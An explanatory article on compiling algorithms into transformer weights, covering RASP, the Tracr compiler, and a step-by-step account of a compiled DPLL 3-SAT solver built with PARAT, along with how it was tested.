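# Compiling algorithms into transformer weights, and whether compiled models can be trusted on untested inputs

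## What does it mean to compile an algorithm into a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. Its output for a given input depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a language model) that it uses to multiply and add up the values passing through it. Developers nearly always find these weights by training. They start from random values, run the network on examples, and use an optimisation procedure called gradient descent to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and it is hard to tell afterwards what procedure the network has learned.

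Compiling an algorithm into a transformer means starting with the algorithm, such as one for sorting a list or solving a logic puzzle, and calculating weights that make the transformer carry it out. The word comes from programming, where a compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. Here the weights take the place of those instructions. A *compiled model* is a network whose weights came from a construction or a program, and a *trained model* is one whose weights came from gradient descent on examples or rewards.

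The idea is older than transformers. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, translated logical rules about DNA sequences into the links and weights of a small network, so that it gave the same classifications as the rules. They then trained the network on examples to correct the rules' mistakes. The compiled programs have since become much bigger. According to *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026), by November 2026 researchers had compiled a processor and a file system into open-weight language models of the Qwen family.

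An advantage of a compiled model is that there is a written description of what it is supposed to do. It is harder to tell how far to trust that description on untested inputs, which depends on some details of how transformers work.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. Language models use words or pieces of words as tokens, but a compiled model can use whatever symbols its algorithm needs, such as digits or brackets. The network first replaces each token with its token embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) stored in a table. The later layers have no built-in representation of token order, so the network also adds a position embedding, a second vector that depends on the token's place in the sequence.

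The sum of the two is the initial value of the *residual stream*, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector serves as the network's memory during a forward pass. Because layers only add to it, a layer can erase a value only by adding its negative.

*Attention heads* are the parts that move information between positions. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score $s_{ij}$ between position *i* and position *j* is the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, meaning that the head multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

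$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\beta s_{ik}}}$$

The head averages the values of all positions using these weights and adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*. In most language models, a mask sets the weight of every later position to zero, so information flows only forwards.

The factor β, the *attention sharpness*, controls how strongly attention favours the best-scoring position. Suppose there are two positions, with scores 1 and 0. At β = 1 the first gets 73% of the weight and the second gets 27%. At β = 10 the split is 99.995% to 0.005%. It never reaches 100 to 0, because an exponential is never zero. Theorists therefore often work with an idealisation, *hard attention*, in which the best-scoring position takes all the weight (or positions tied for the best score share it equally). A common way to build a compiled model is to design it as if attention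 were hard, then make β large enough that the difference has little effect.

The other main component, the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry, replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix. These steps are enough to compute logical functions. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) computes AND, because it is 1 only when both are 1. ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*) computes exclusive OR, because it is 1 only when exactly one of them is 1.

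*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such recipes, gives a general version. The layer has one hidden unit for every possible combination of inputs. Each unit's weights are set so that it outputs 1 for its own combination and 0 for all others, and the second matrix holds the desired answers. This makes the layer a lookup table, which is exact for yes-or-no inputs. With such inputs, the number of units doubles with each added input, so ten inputs need 1,024 units and thirty need over a billion.

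After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. A language model uses the scores at the last position to pick the next token, appends it to the sequence, and runs again. Under *greedy decoding* it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input produces the same output, apart from hardware effects. Greedy decoding also hides small errors, such as a slightly blurred attention average, as long as the correct token still has the highest score.

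A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through them can only do a fixed amount of work. Algorithms that need more steps can use a *chain of thought*, the intermediate tokens that a model writes before its answer. A compiled model can use these tokens as working memory. In the construction in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), each step writes out the address and new value of every memory cell it changes. To read a cell later, an attention head finds the most recent entry with that address.

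### RASP: a programming language shaped like a transformer

Writing all these matrices by hand is slow and easy to get wrong, and a finished matrix reveals little about the idea behind it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed a small programming language, RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of the network. (The name stands for Restricted Access Sequence Processing.)

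RASP programs work with sequences as long as the input. Two are built in: `tokens` is the input itself, and `indices` lists the positions, counted from 0. Elementwise operations act on each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. For example, on the input "hi", `indices + 1` gives [1, 2].

To combine information from different positions, a program needs two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, which together describe an attention head. `select` compares every pair of positions and produces a grid of true and false values. For example, it can let each position select itself and all earlier positions. With three positions, the first selects only itself, the second selects two, and the third selects all three. `aggregate` then averages a sequence over the selected positions, so averaging [10, 20, 30] over this grid gives [10, 15, 20].

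RASP programs can be very short. To reverse a word, each position selects the one equally far from the other end and copies its token. This requires the word's length, which is not built into RASP but can be computed with attention. The program marks the first position with 1 and all others with 0, then attention averages these values over all positions to get 1/*n*, which a feed-forward layer inverts. The language leaves out operations that a transformer can't perform. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, and whether one position selects another can depend only on those two positions.

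RASP programs turn one sequence into another, while language models predict the next token. To get a next-token prediction from a RASP program, *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023) takes the last token of the program's output.

Weiss and colleagues' tool traces a program and works out how many layers and heads it needs. It does not generate the weights, which they considered "beyond the scope of this work".

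### How Tracr turns a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler from Google DeepMind that turns a RASP program into a working transformer. Its main intended use is testing interpretability tools on networks whose inner workings are known in advance.

The compiler first turns the program into a graph with one node for each operation. It then works out every value each variable could take. This is feasible only because the user has to declare a vocabulary and a maximum input length beforehand, which makes the number of possible inputs finite.

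Next, each variable gets dimensions in the residual stream that no other variable uses. By default, Tracr treats a variable as categorical and gives it one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. It stores each quantity that needs averaging as a number in a single dimension.

Now the compiler, which never runs gradient descent, can translate the operations one at a time. A function on categories becomes a feed-forward lookup table. A function on plain numbers becomes a feed-forward layer that approximates it by sorting the input into buckets around the values that can occur. A `select` becomes the matrices that produce queries and keys, and the matching `aggregate` becomes the matrices that read the values and write out the average. Finally, Tracr orders the pieces so that each comes after those it depends on, and fills any unused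 slot with a layer that does nothing.

A tiny program shows what comes out. It computes, for each position, what fraction of the tokens so far (including the current one) are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Lindner and colleagues run the compiled version on the four tokens x, a, c, x, with a start marker in front. The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Six hold the token (the letters a, b, c and x, the start marker and a padding symbol), five hold the position, and one is always 1. The last two hold the program's variables, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The table below lists four of the 14 dimensions, in the order [token is x, constant, `is_x`, `frac_prevs`], and omits the other ten, which never change.

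| Token | After embedding | After the first feed-forward layer | After the second attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | [0, 1, 0, 0] | [0, 1, 0, 0] | [0, 1, 0, 0] |
| x | [1, 1, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 1, 0] | [1, 1, 1, 1] |
| a | [0, 1, 0, 0] | [0, 1, 0, 0] | [0, 1, 0, 1/2] |
| c | [0, 1, 0, 0] | [0, 1, 0, 0] | [0, 1, 0, 1/3] |
| x | [1, 1, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 1, 0] | [1, 1, 1, 1/2] |

The network's first attention layer and last feed-forward layer do nothing. The first feed-forward layer looks up whether each token is "x" and writes the result into the third entry.

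In the next attention layer, the query-key matrix for the position of "c" gives a score of 1 to each position that the program selects, here the first x, the a and the c itself. The final x gets 0 because it comes later. The start marker gets ½, so it receives nearly all the weight only when the program has selected nothing. Softmax could not otherwise express an empty selection, because its weights must add up to one. Tracr then multiplies all scores by 100, its default sharpness, so the softmax works with 50 for the start marker, 100 for each of the three selected tokens and 0 for the final x. Each selected token receives about a third of the weight, and the two unselected positions together get less than one part in 10²². The average of `is_x` over the selected tokens is (1 + 0 + 0)/3, so the head writes 1/3.

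Without the factor of 100, the same matrices would give wrong answers. At the first "x", the program selects only that token, and the correct output is 1. With unscaled scores, much of the attention weight goes to the start marker and the later tokens, and the output is about 0.50. So even for a three-line program, whether the network follows the program depends on a scaling factor that the program doesn't specify.

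Counting takes an extra step because attention can only average. To sort a list of distinct numbers, a program has to count how many are smaller than each one. Tracr's head attends to those smaller numbers, which carry the value 0, and to the start marker, which carries the value 1. If *w* numbers are smaller, the average is 1/(1 + *w*), and the following feed-forward layer converts that back into *w*. For example, if three numbers are smaller, the average is 1/4, which the layer converts into 3.

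Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the RASP paper, though they had to rewrite a few. The resulting networks are wasteful because a variable keeps its dimensions through every layer, even if only one layer needs it. They also differ from the transformers that companies deploy. Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, which those models use repeatedly to rescale the residual stream. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out that RASP and Tracr also rely on absolute position embeddings and on added constants in the feed-forward layers, both of which current language models lack.

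Newer tools close some of this gap. Rousell's *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* describes TLang, a language that handles the rotary position encoding of modern models, which makes attention depend on relative distance, and lets features share dimensions. But the programmer has to work at a level much closer to the individual neurons and heads.

### Existence, construction and learning

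"A transformer can sort" might mean that suitable weights exist, that someone has a method for writing them down, or that training would find them. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A proof that a transformer can implement an algorithm may assume hard attention or unlimited numerical precision, and it need not produce a model that anyone could load and run. Constructing the transformer means producing that model, which requires settling details a proof can skip, such as how sharp the attention must be for softmax to work. Tracr is a construction in this sense because it outputs numerical weights, each of which can be inspected. A successful construction also proves that such a transformer exists, at least for that program and input size. It doesn't show whether gradient descent, starting from random weights and training on examples,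 would find a similar solution.

In an early test, Weiss and colleagues trained transformers with exactly the number of layers and heads that their RASP programs required, and most reached at least 99.5% accuracy. But the networks did not always learn the program. In one that learned to reverse its input, a head in the second layer matched the program's selection perfectly, but the head in the first layer, which should have spread its attention evenly to measure the length, gave more weight to the last position.

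The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, yet transformers with a single layer still averaged 99.0%. They seem to have relied on the small alphabet in the training data. A single attention head that attends equally to every position can count how often each symbol occurs, and the output at each position can be computed from those counts. This algorithm works well for a small alphabet, but it differs from the RASP program, which has no such restriction.

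On three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues added a training signal that pushed attention towards the program's own patterns. The networks learned similar patterns and scored above 99%. So training could reach the intended solution when the training signal came from a known solution.

Similarly, the more recent *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) proves, by constructing the weights, that a certain kind of network can apply any set of if-then rules from a broad class. The paper states that this does not show gradient descent will find those weights, and in its experiments gradient descent ended far from them. Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs was still sometimes substantial. Training had apparently found another solution, in which each rule was spread across many weights rather than stored in one place.

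A trained transformer's failure at a task also doesn't prove that transformers can't represent a solution, since the problem may be the training. The clearest way to find out is to compile a transformer that does the task. Researchers have used later compilers, including ALTA, for this kind of comparison.

### Specification, design range and tested range

A compiled model's *specification* is the program or precise description that the model is meant to carry out. In the example above, it is the three lines of RASP. The network can behave differently from its specification, as it would have if Tracr had left its scores unscaled.

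The *design range* is the set of inputs for which someone constructed the weights. Tracr makes this range explicit. The example in DeepMind's documentation is a program that reverses a list, compiled with the vocabulary 1, 2 and 3 and a maximum length of five. The RASP program can reverse a list of any length, but the compiled network has position embeddings only for short lists, and its lookup tables cover only the values that can arise with short lists.

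Limits of this kind are common. In their cookbook, Yang and colleagues allow the weights to depend on a maximum length *N*, as long as a suitable network exists for every *N*.

Sometimes a single number sets the limit. One of their recipes checks whether brackets balance by keeping a running count of open minus closed brackets and raising an error signal wherever the count goes negative. Because attention averages, the signal shrinks as the text grows, and in a text of *n* brackets it can be as small as 1/*n*². The final layer needs a threshold to turn the signal into a yes or no, and the builder has to choose one that suits the longest text the network is meant to handle. A threshold of 0.01 works for texts of up to ten brackets. If a text has a hundred brackets and one fault at the very end, the signal is only 0.0001. The specification is the same for both lengths and still requires an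 output of 1, but the network outputs 0.01, which any sensible reader would take for a 0.

The *tested range* is the set of inputs on which someone has run the model and checked the answer. It can be much smaller than the design range. DeepMind's documentation, for example, shows only one run of the reversal network, which correctly turns 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1. The tested range can also be larger than the design range, if someone tries inputs the builder never planned for and finds that they work. A trained model has a tested range but no design range, because nobody worked out its weights with particular inputs in mind. People can judge it only by the data it was trained on and the tests it has passed.

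The difference between the two ranges hardly matters for the reversal network, because there are at most 363 lists of up to five symbols and a laptop could check them all in moments. Other problems have far too many possible inputs to check. One is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle for which a later compiler called PARAT can produce a solver. Its input is a list of clauses, each of which puts a condition on up to three true-or-false variables. With 20 variables there are 9,120 different clauses that use exactly three of them, which gives more than 10¹⁹⁷ different formulas of 80 clauses. Nearly all of the design range of a compiled solver that size will stay untested, however long the testing lasts.

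## How is a SAT solver written into transformer weights?

SAT, short for Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A small example is

(x1 or x2) and (x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or x3).

Each bracket is a *clause*. The items in a clause are *literals*, each of which is a variable or its negation. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true, and the formula is true only if all its clauses are. This formula is satisfiable because it is true when x1 and x3 are true, whatever the value of x2. Adding the clause (not x1 or not x3) would make it unsatisfiable, because the two clauses that contain x2 can both be true only if x1 is true, while the other two would require x1 to be false.

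In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three literals. This doesn't make the problem fundamentally easier, since adding variables can turn any SAT formula into a 3-SAT formula with the same answer. Trying every assignment works for small formulas, but the number of assignments doubles with each variable and passes a million at 20. Both SAT and 3-SAT are NP-complete, so a fast method for solving every instance of either would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, including many in scheduling and planning. The known algorithms are often quick in practice, but all of them need exponentially many steps on some formulas.

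### Deduce, guess, backtrack

DPLL, the classic procedure for SAT, dates from the early 1960s and is named after Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland. It builds up a *partial assignment*, which gives values to some variables and leaves the rest open.

DPLL extends the assignment by deduction wherever possible. If all but one of a clause's literals are false and the last is unassigned, it must be true. For example, once x1 is false, the clause (x1 or x2) can only be true if x2 is true. This step is called *unit propagation*, and one deduction often makes another possible.

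When there is nothing to deduce, DPLL guesses a value for an unassigned variable and records it as a guess. A contradiction occurs if every literal of some clause becomes false. DPLL then backtracks by returning to its most recent guess, discarding everything that came after, and giving that variable the opposite value. The new value doesn't count as a guess, because DPLL has ruled out the alternative. If a contradiction occurs with no guesses left to reverse, the formula is unsatisfiable.

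Most modern solvers also learn a new clause from each contradiction and can jump back over several guesses at once. But the basic version can eventually solve every formula, and Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) wrote that version into a transformer in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*

The main theorem is that for any maximum number of variables *p* and any maximum number of clauses *c*, there is a transformer that gives the correct answer for every 3-SAT formula within those limits. It has seven layers with five attention heads each, however large *p* is. The width of the residual stream grows in proportion to *p*, and the number of parameters grows as O(*p*²), so doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples the size of the network. Its chain of thought is at most *p* · 2^(*p*+1) tokens long, which is enough to try all 2^*p* assignments at up to 2*p* tokens each.

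In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) describe the theorem's construction as non-uniform, meaning that each problem size gets its own network. The limits *p* and *c* are therefore the design range, and the specification is DPLL.

### The tokens

The input uses a standard text format for SAT formulas. A positive number stands for a variable, a negative number for its negation, and 0 ends a clause. The example formula becomes

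`1 2 0 1 -2 0 -1 3 0`

with a start marker in front and an end-of-formula marker behind. The model then generates its trace. It writes `D` (for "decision") before each guess, and a literal without a `D` is either a deduction or a reversed guess. `[BT]` stands for backtracking and begins a new attempt. The trace ends with `SAT` or `UNSAT`. For 20 variables, the whole vocabulary has 47 tokens: 40 literals and seven others.

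The current partial assignment consists of the literals since the last `[BT]`, or since the end of the formula if the model hasn't backtracked yet. The text is the model's only record of its search, so the model recomputes its place in the search from the text so far each time it generates a token.

### Clauses and assignments as vectors

The construction represents a clause and a partial assignment in the same way, as a vector with 2*p* entries, one for each possible literal. With three variables there are six entries, which stand for x1, x2, x3, not x1, not x2 and not x3, in that order. The vector *E*(*C*) of a clause *C* has a 1 for each literal in the clause:

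| Clause | *E*(*C*) |
|---|---|
| (x1 or x2) | [1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0] |
| (x1 or not x2) | [1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0] |
| (not x1 or x3) | [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0] |

The vector *E*(*A*) of a partial assignment *A* has a 1 for each true literal. If x1 is false and the other variables are unassigned, *E*(*A*) is [0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0].

DPLL also has to distinguish false literals from open ones. The construction does this with a second vector, here called *N*(*A*), which has a 1 for every literal that is *not false*, meaning true or still open. When x1 is false and the other variables are open, *N*(*A*) is [0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The network computes it from *E*(*A*) by swapping the entries for each variable and its negation and subtracting each entry from 1. This works because a literal is not false exactly when its negation is not true. A third vector, *V*(*A*), has a 1 for both literals of every variable that already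 has a value, so in this example it is [1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0].

Now every question that DPLL asks about the formula comes down to dot products. The product *E*(*C*) · *E*(*A*) counts the true literals in a clause, and *E*(*C*) · *N*(*A*) counts those that are not false. The assignment satisfies the formula if every clause has at least one true literal:

$$\min_C \; E(C)\cdot E(A) \ge 1$$

It contradicts the formula if some clause has only false literals:

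$$\min_C \; E(C)\cdot N(A) = 0$$

And a clause permits a deduction if exactly one of its literals is not false and that literal is open. The set *D* of all literals that the model can deduce in one step has the vector

$$E(D) = \max\Big(0,\; \min\Big(1, \sum_{C:\,E(C)\cdot N(A)=1} E(C)\Big) - V(A)\Big)$$

where max and min apply to each entry separately. The sum collects all literals from the clauses with a count of one. The inner min turns any larger number back into 1, in case several clauses contain the same literal. Subtracting *V*(*A*) removes variables that already have values, and the outer max clears away any negative numbers left over.

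A clause whose only non-false literal is already true also has a count of one, although there is nothing left in it to deduce. Subtracting *V*(*A*) in the last formula handles this case by removing all of the clause's literals.

### Checking all clauses with one head

Attention scores are dot products, so if the query encodes the partial assignment and the keys encode the clauses, a single head compares the assignment with every clause in one pass. The number of layers does not depend on the number of clauses.

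The formulas select the smallest count, but attention gives the most weight to the largest score, so the construction puts a minus sign in the keys. In the test for satisfaction, each clause's score is minus its number of true literals. A clause with no true literal scores 0, and all others score −1 or less. Only the `0` token at the end of a clause represents that clause, so a large penalty keeps attention off the formula's other tokens and the trace.

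The start marker has a fixed score of −0.5, which is lower than the score of a clause with no true literal and higher than that of a clause with at least one. The head therefore attends to the start marker only if every clause has a true literal. The value is 1 at the start marker and 0 everywhere else, so the head outputs 1 if the formula is satisfied and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose x1 and x3 are true in the example. Each of the three clauses has one true literal and scores −1. With the attention sharpness β = 20 that Pan and colleagues use, the scores become −10 for the start marker and −20 for each clause. After the softmax, the start marker gets about 99.99% of the weight. If x1 is false and no other variable has a value, the clauses (x1 or x2) and (x1 or not x2) both score 0, and the start marker's share falls to about 0.002%. A smaller β would make the two cases harder to tell apart.

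The contradiction test works the same way, but it uses *N*(*A*) as the query and the values are reversed, with 0 for the start marker and 1 for each clause. It outputs 1 if any clause has only false literals.

For deductions, the start marker's score changes to −1.5. Clauses with one non-false literal score −1, so the head attends to them. If every clause has two or more, the head attends to the start marker and outputs zeros. When the head attends to several clauses, it averages their vectors, but the formula requires their sum. A literal that occurs in one of ten selected clauses would get a value of 0.1. The construction therefore multiplies the clause vectors by *c*, the maximum number of clauses. The head can select at most *c* clauses, so every literal in a selected clause gets a value of at least 1, which the feed-forward layer caps at 1. This multiplier is one of the places where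 the weights contain a number set by the design range.

One description of the construction in the paper has the model count false literals instead and look for clauses with two of them. This assumes every clause has exactly three literals. In the example, no clause has two false literals after x1 becomes false, so a model built that way would miss the deduction and have to guess x2. It would still reach the right answer, but less directly. The code that Pan and colleagues compiled counts literals that are not false, which also works for shorter clauses.

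### Choosing the next token

After these checks, several continuations may be possible at once. There may be a literal to deduce, for instance, while other variables remain open for guessing. The output layer chooses according to a fixed ranking, in which the highest rule that applies determines the next token:

| Rank | Situation | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every clause is true | `SAT` |
| 2 | Some clause is false, and the current attempt contains no guess | `UNSAT` |
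| 3 | Some clause is false, and the latest token is not `[BT]` | `[BT]` |
| 4 | The new attempt has reached the point where the failed one made its last guess | The opposite of that guess |
| 5 | The new attempt has not reached that point yet | The next token of the failed attempt |
| 6 | There is something to deduce | A deducible literal |
| 7 | The latest token is not `D` | `D` |
| 8 | None of the above | A literal of an open variable |

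A transformer outputs only a score for each token, so the construction uses powers of two to imitate an "if … else" chain of ranked rules. When it applies, the rule ranked 1 adds 128 points to its token, the rule ranked 2 adds 64, and so on down to 1 point for rank 8. Each rule adds more points than all the lower-ranked rules combined (for rank 1, 128 against 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 127), so greedy decoding picks the token of the highest-ranked rule that applies.

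The scoring formula printed in the paper swaps ranks 2 and 3, giving 64 points to `[BT]` and 32 to `UNSAT`. A model built from it would try to backtrack when there was no guess left to reverse. The list of rules and the compiled code have the right order. This small error shows that a written specification can contain mistakes. Running such a model on a single unsatisfiable formula would have exposed this one.

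For rank 8, the code uses a rule of thumb that favours literals occurring often in the clauses that still need to be satisfied. In the example, this would be x1, which occurs in two of the three clauses. The model would guess x1, deduce x3 and stop, producing the trace `D 1 3 SAT`. To see the model backtrack, suppose instead that its first guess is "not x1".

### The example in full

At the start, no variable has a value. No clause has a true literal, and each has two that are not false, so there is no contradiction and nothing to deduce. The model writes `D` and then, by assumption, `-1`.

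The assignment vector is now *E*(*A*) = [0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0], and *N*(*A*) = [0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The dot products with *N*(*A*) are

- (x1 or x2): [1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0] · [0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] = 1
- (x1 or not x2): [1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0] · [0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] = 1
- (not x1 or x3): [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0] · [0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] = 2

None of them is 0, so there is no contradiction yet. Two clauses have a count of one, and their vectors add up to [2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0]. Cutting the 2 back to 1 gives [1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0]. Subtracting *V*(*A*) = [1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0] and clearing the negative entry leaves

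*E*(*D*) = [0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0].

This vector contains both x2 and "not x2", because (x1 or x2) requires x2 to be true and (x1 or not x2) requires it to be false. The guess was therefore wrong, but the contradiction test doesn't detect this yet because it only detects clauses whose literals are all already false. The tokens `2` and `-2` have the same score, and the tie presumably goes to `2`, which comes first in the vocabulary. Either token would make one of the two clauses false, so the choice doesn't matter.

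With `2` added, *E*(*A*) is [0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0] and *N*(*A*) is [0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1]. For the clause (x1 or not x2), the dot product is now

[1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0] · [0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1] = 0.

Both of the clause's literals are false and the current attempt contains a guess, so the model writes `[BT]`. The last guess was the first thing in the failed attempt, so there is nothing before it to copy, and the model next writes the opposite value, `1`. It writes no `D` in front because x1 is no longer a guess.

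Now *E*(*A*) is [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0] and *N*(*A*) is [1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1]. The clauses (x1 or x2) and (x1 or not x2) each have two literals that are not false, while (not x1 or x3) has one:

[0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0] · [1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1] = 1.

After the subtraction only x3 remains, so the model writes `3`. *E*(*A*) is then [1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0], and its dot product with each of the three clause vectors is 1. Every clause therefore has a true literal, and the model writes `SAT` without giving x2 a value.

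The whole trace is `D -1 2 [BT] 1 3 SAT`. The table lists the counts used to produce it, with true literals before the slash and non-false literals after it.

| Current assignment | (x1 or x2) | (x1 or not x2) | (not x1 or x3) | The model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | `D -1` |
| not x1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 | `2` |
| not x1, x2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 | `[BT] 1` |
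| x1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 | `3` |
| x1, x3 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | `SAT` |

If the formula also had the clause (not x1 or not x3), the trace would be the same up to `3`. That token would make the new clause false, and the model would write `UNSAT` because the current attempt contains no `D`.

### What the seven layers do

The fifth layer performs all the logical tests. The four layers before it mostly identify which tokens belong together, because the input is only a sequence of tokens and doesn't yet contain clause vectors.

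Each token's position embedding is its position number, stored in one dimension. The first layer marks the separators (the `0` tokens, the end-of-formula marker and `[BT]`) and the `D` tokens by copying their position numbers into separate dimensions, which stay at zero for all other tokens. In the second layer, one head uses the separator numbers as attention scores. Later positions have larger numbers, so the most recent separator always gets the highest score. Another head does the same for `D`. The third layer copies some of these results from each token to the next, so each separator also has access to the position of the separator before it.

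Several heads have to read from one exact position, and the construction does this with a bit of algebra. To find position *s*, the query is (*s*², *s*, 1) and the key at position *j* is (−1, 2*j*, −*j*²). Their dot product is

$$-s^2 + 2sj - j^2 = -(s-j)^2$$

which is 0 at the right position and negative everywhere else. If *s* is 7, then positions 6 and 8 score −1, and positions 5 and 9 score −4.

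The fourth layer builds the vectors. At each token, a head attends equally to all tokens since the previous separator and averages their literals. At the `0` that ends (x1 or x2), it averages over the tokens `1`, `2` and `0` and gets 1/3 for each of the two literals. The feed-forward layer then multiplies by three, the distance to the previous separator, to recover *E*(*C*). In the trace, the same head produces *E*(*A*), because an assignment is also a run of literals after a separator.

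An ordinary ReLU layer can only approximate the product of two numbers. Pan and colleagues instead use a variant called ReGLU, which multiplies one half of its values by the ReLU of the other half. It can compute *xy* exactly as *x* · ReLU(*y*) − *x* · ReLU(−*y*). For *x* = 3 and *y* = −2, this gives 0 − 6 = −6. The squares of the position numbers are computed the same way.

The fourth layer also prepares for backtracking. Suppose the failed attempt was `D 2 D 1 -4 3`, with guesses for x2 and then x1. The new attempt should change only the guess for x1. At each step after `[BT]`, the model computes the current token's distance from `[BT]`, finds the token at the same distance from the previous separator, and copies the token that followed it. This produces `D 2`. The next token to copy would be the second `D`, but because it introduces the last guess, the model writes `-1` instead. Copying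 makes the trace longer, but it keeps the whole current assignment in one stretch of text, so a single head can add it up.

The sixth layer combines test results, such as "some clause is false" and "the current attempt contains no guess". One combination, the condition in rank 3, prevents the model from writing `[BT]` twice in a row. This condition is needed because, at the `[BT]` token, the tokens since the previous separator are still the failed attempt, so the contradiction test still gives 1. The seventh layer switches the copied token on or off, and the output layer applies the ranking.

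### PARAT: from array code to weights

Pan and colleagues first tried to turn the theorem into a working network with Tracr, but it was badly suited to the job. A Tracr variable is either a category or a single number, whereas the SAT solver needs vectors with 2*p* entries. Tracr also gives each possible position its own dimension, and combining two such variables takes a lookup table whose number of parameters grows as the cube of the context length. For 800 tokens the cube is 512 million, about a hundred times the number of parameters in their final SAT solver.

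PARAT (short for ParametricTransformer), a compiler written for this purpose, turns the SAT solver into transformer weights. Its programs look like NumPy, Python's standard array library. Each variable is an array with one row per token and as many columns as the programmer wants. A program can add, multiply and compare arrays, pick out columns, or use one array to look up rows in another. The central operation for moving information between tokens is `Mean`, which performs hard attention by averaging the values at the positions with the highest score.

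With simplified names, the test for whether an assignment satisfies the formula looks like this:

```
query = [current, 1]
key = [-current, -20 * not_clause_end]
satisfied = Mean(query, key, is_start, start_bonus=19.5) > 0
```

The array `current` contains the literals since the previous separator. In the query it is the assignment, and in the key at the end of a clause it is that clause. All tokens that don't end a clause lose 20 points, but the start marker gets 19.5 back, which leaves it at the −0.5 described above. The full solver program, including helper functions, is about 200 lines long.

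PARAT compiles the solver in much the same stages as Tracr. It reduces every operation to five basic types: attention, feed-forward layers, linear maps, position embeddings and token embeddings. It then multiplies consecutive linear maps into one. Finally, it creates a model in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, and fills in the weights. The model for 20 variables and 88 clauses has a 502-dimensional residual stream and 5,011,862 parameters.

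A programmer can run the same program at three stages of compilation. The first version follows the array operations without any numerical error, the second uses the basic types, and the third is the finished transformer. If the first version gives a wrong answer, the mistake is in the algorithm. If only the transformer does, the likely cause is softmax, which replaces `Mean` and always leaves a little weight on the wrong positions. This makes a compiled model easier to debug than a trained one, which has no exact version to compare with.

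### Testing the compiled solver

Pan and colleagues tested the 20-variable model on 102,000 formulas, in 51 sets of 2,000. The sets covered three kinds of formula at every number of variables from 4 to 20. All formulas had exactly three literals per clause.

The test formulas all had between 4.1 and 4.4 clauses per variable. Random 3-SAT formulas with few clauses per variable are nearly always satisfiable, and those with many nearly always aren't, with the switch at about 4.26. If the test had covered a wider range, a model could have scored well just by looking at the length of each formula. Near the switch, length is little help in predicting whether a formula is satisfiable.

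The paper used three kinds of test set. The first, which it calls "marginal", contained pairs of formulas that differed in a single literal, one satisfiable and the other not. At 20 variables a formula has more than 320 tokens, so the two are almost identical, and counting how often each symbol occurs is practically no help in telling which one is satisfiable. The second kind contained independent random formulas, and the third contained formulas sampled in a way that favoured some literals over others.

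The compiled model gave the right answer on every formula. This is good evidence that the construction works and that the compiler translated it properly, since a mistake such as faulty copying after `[BT]` would probably have shown up in so many searches. The model solved all 2,000 random formulas with 20 variables correctly, so its error rate on formulas of this kind is very likely below 0.15%.

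But that figure only applies to formulas drawn in the same way. The tests cover a narrow range of sizes, and they include no formulas with short clauses or with unusually few clauses for their number of variables. The three-clause example above is well inside the design range but outside the tested range, because it has two-literal clauses and only three variables. For such formulas, confidence has to come from the construction, including Pan and colleagues' proof that the model's steps match those of DPLL.

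### How long the traces get

The theorem's limit of *p* · 2^(*p*+1) tokens assumes that the model can never deduce anything and has to try every assignment. The actual traces were far shorter. Pan and colleagues found none longer than 8*p* · 2^(0.08*p*) tokens in any test set.

| Variables | Upper bound on observed traces | Worst case in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 128 |
| 10 | 139 | 20,480 |
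| 20 | 485 | 41,943,040 |

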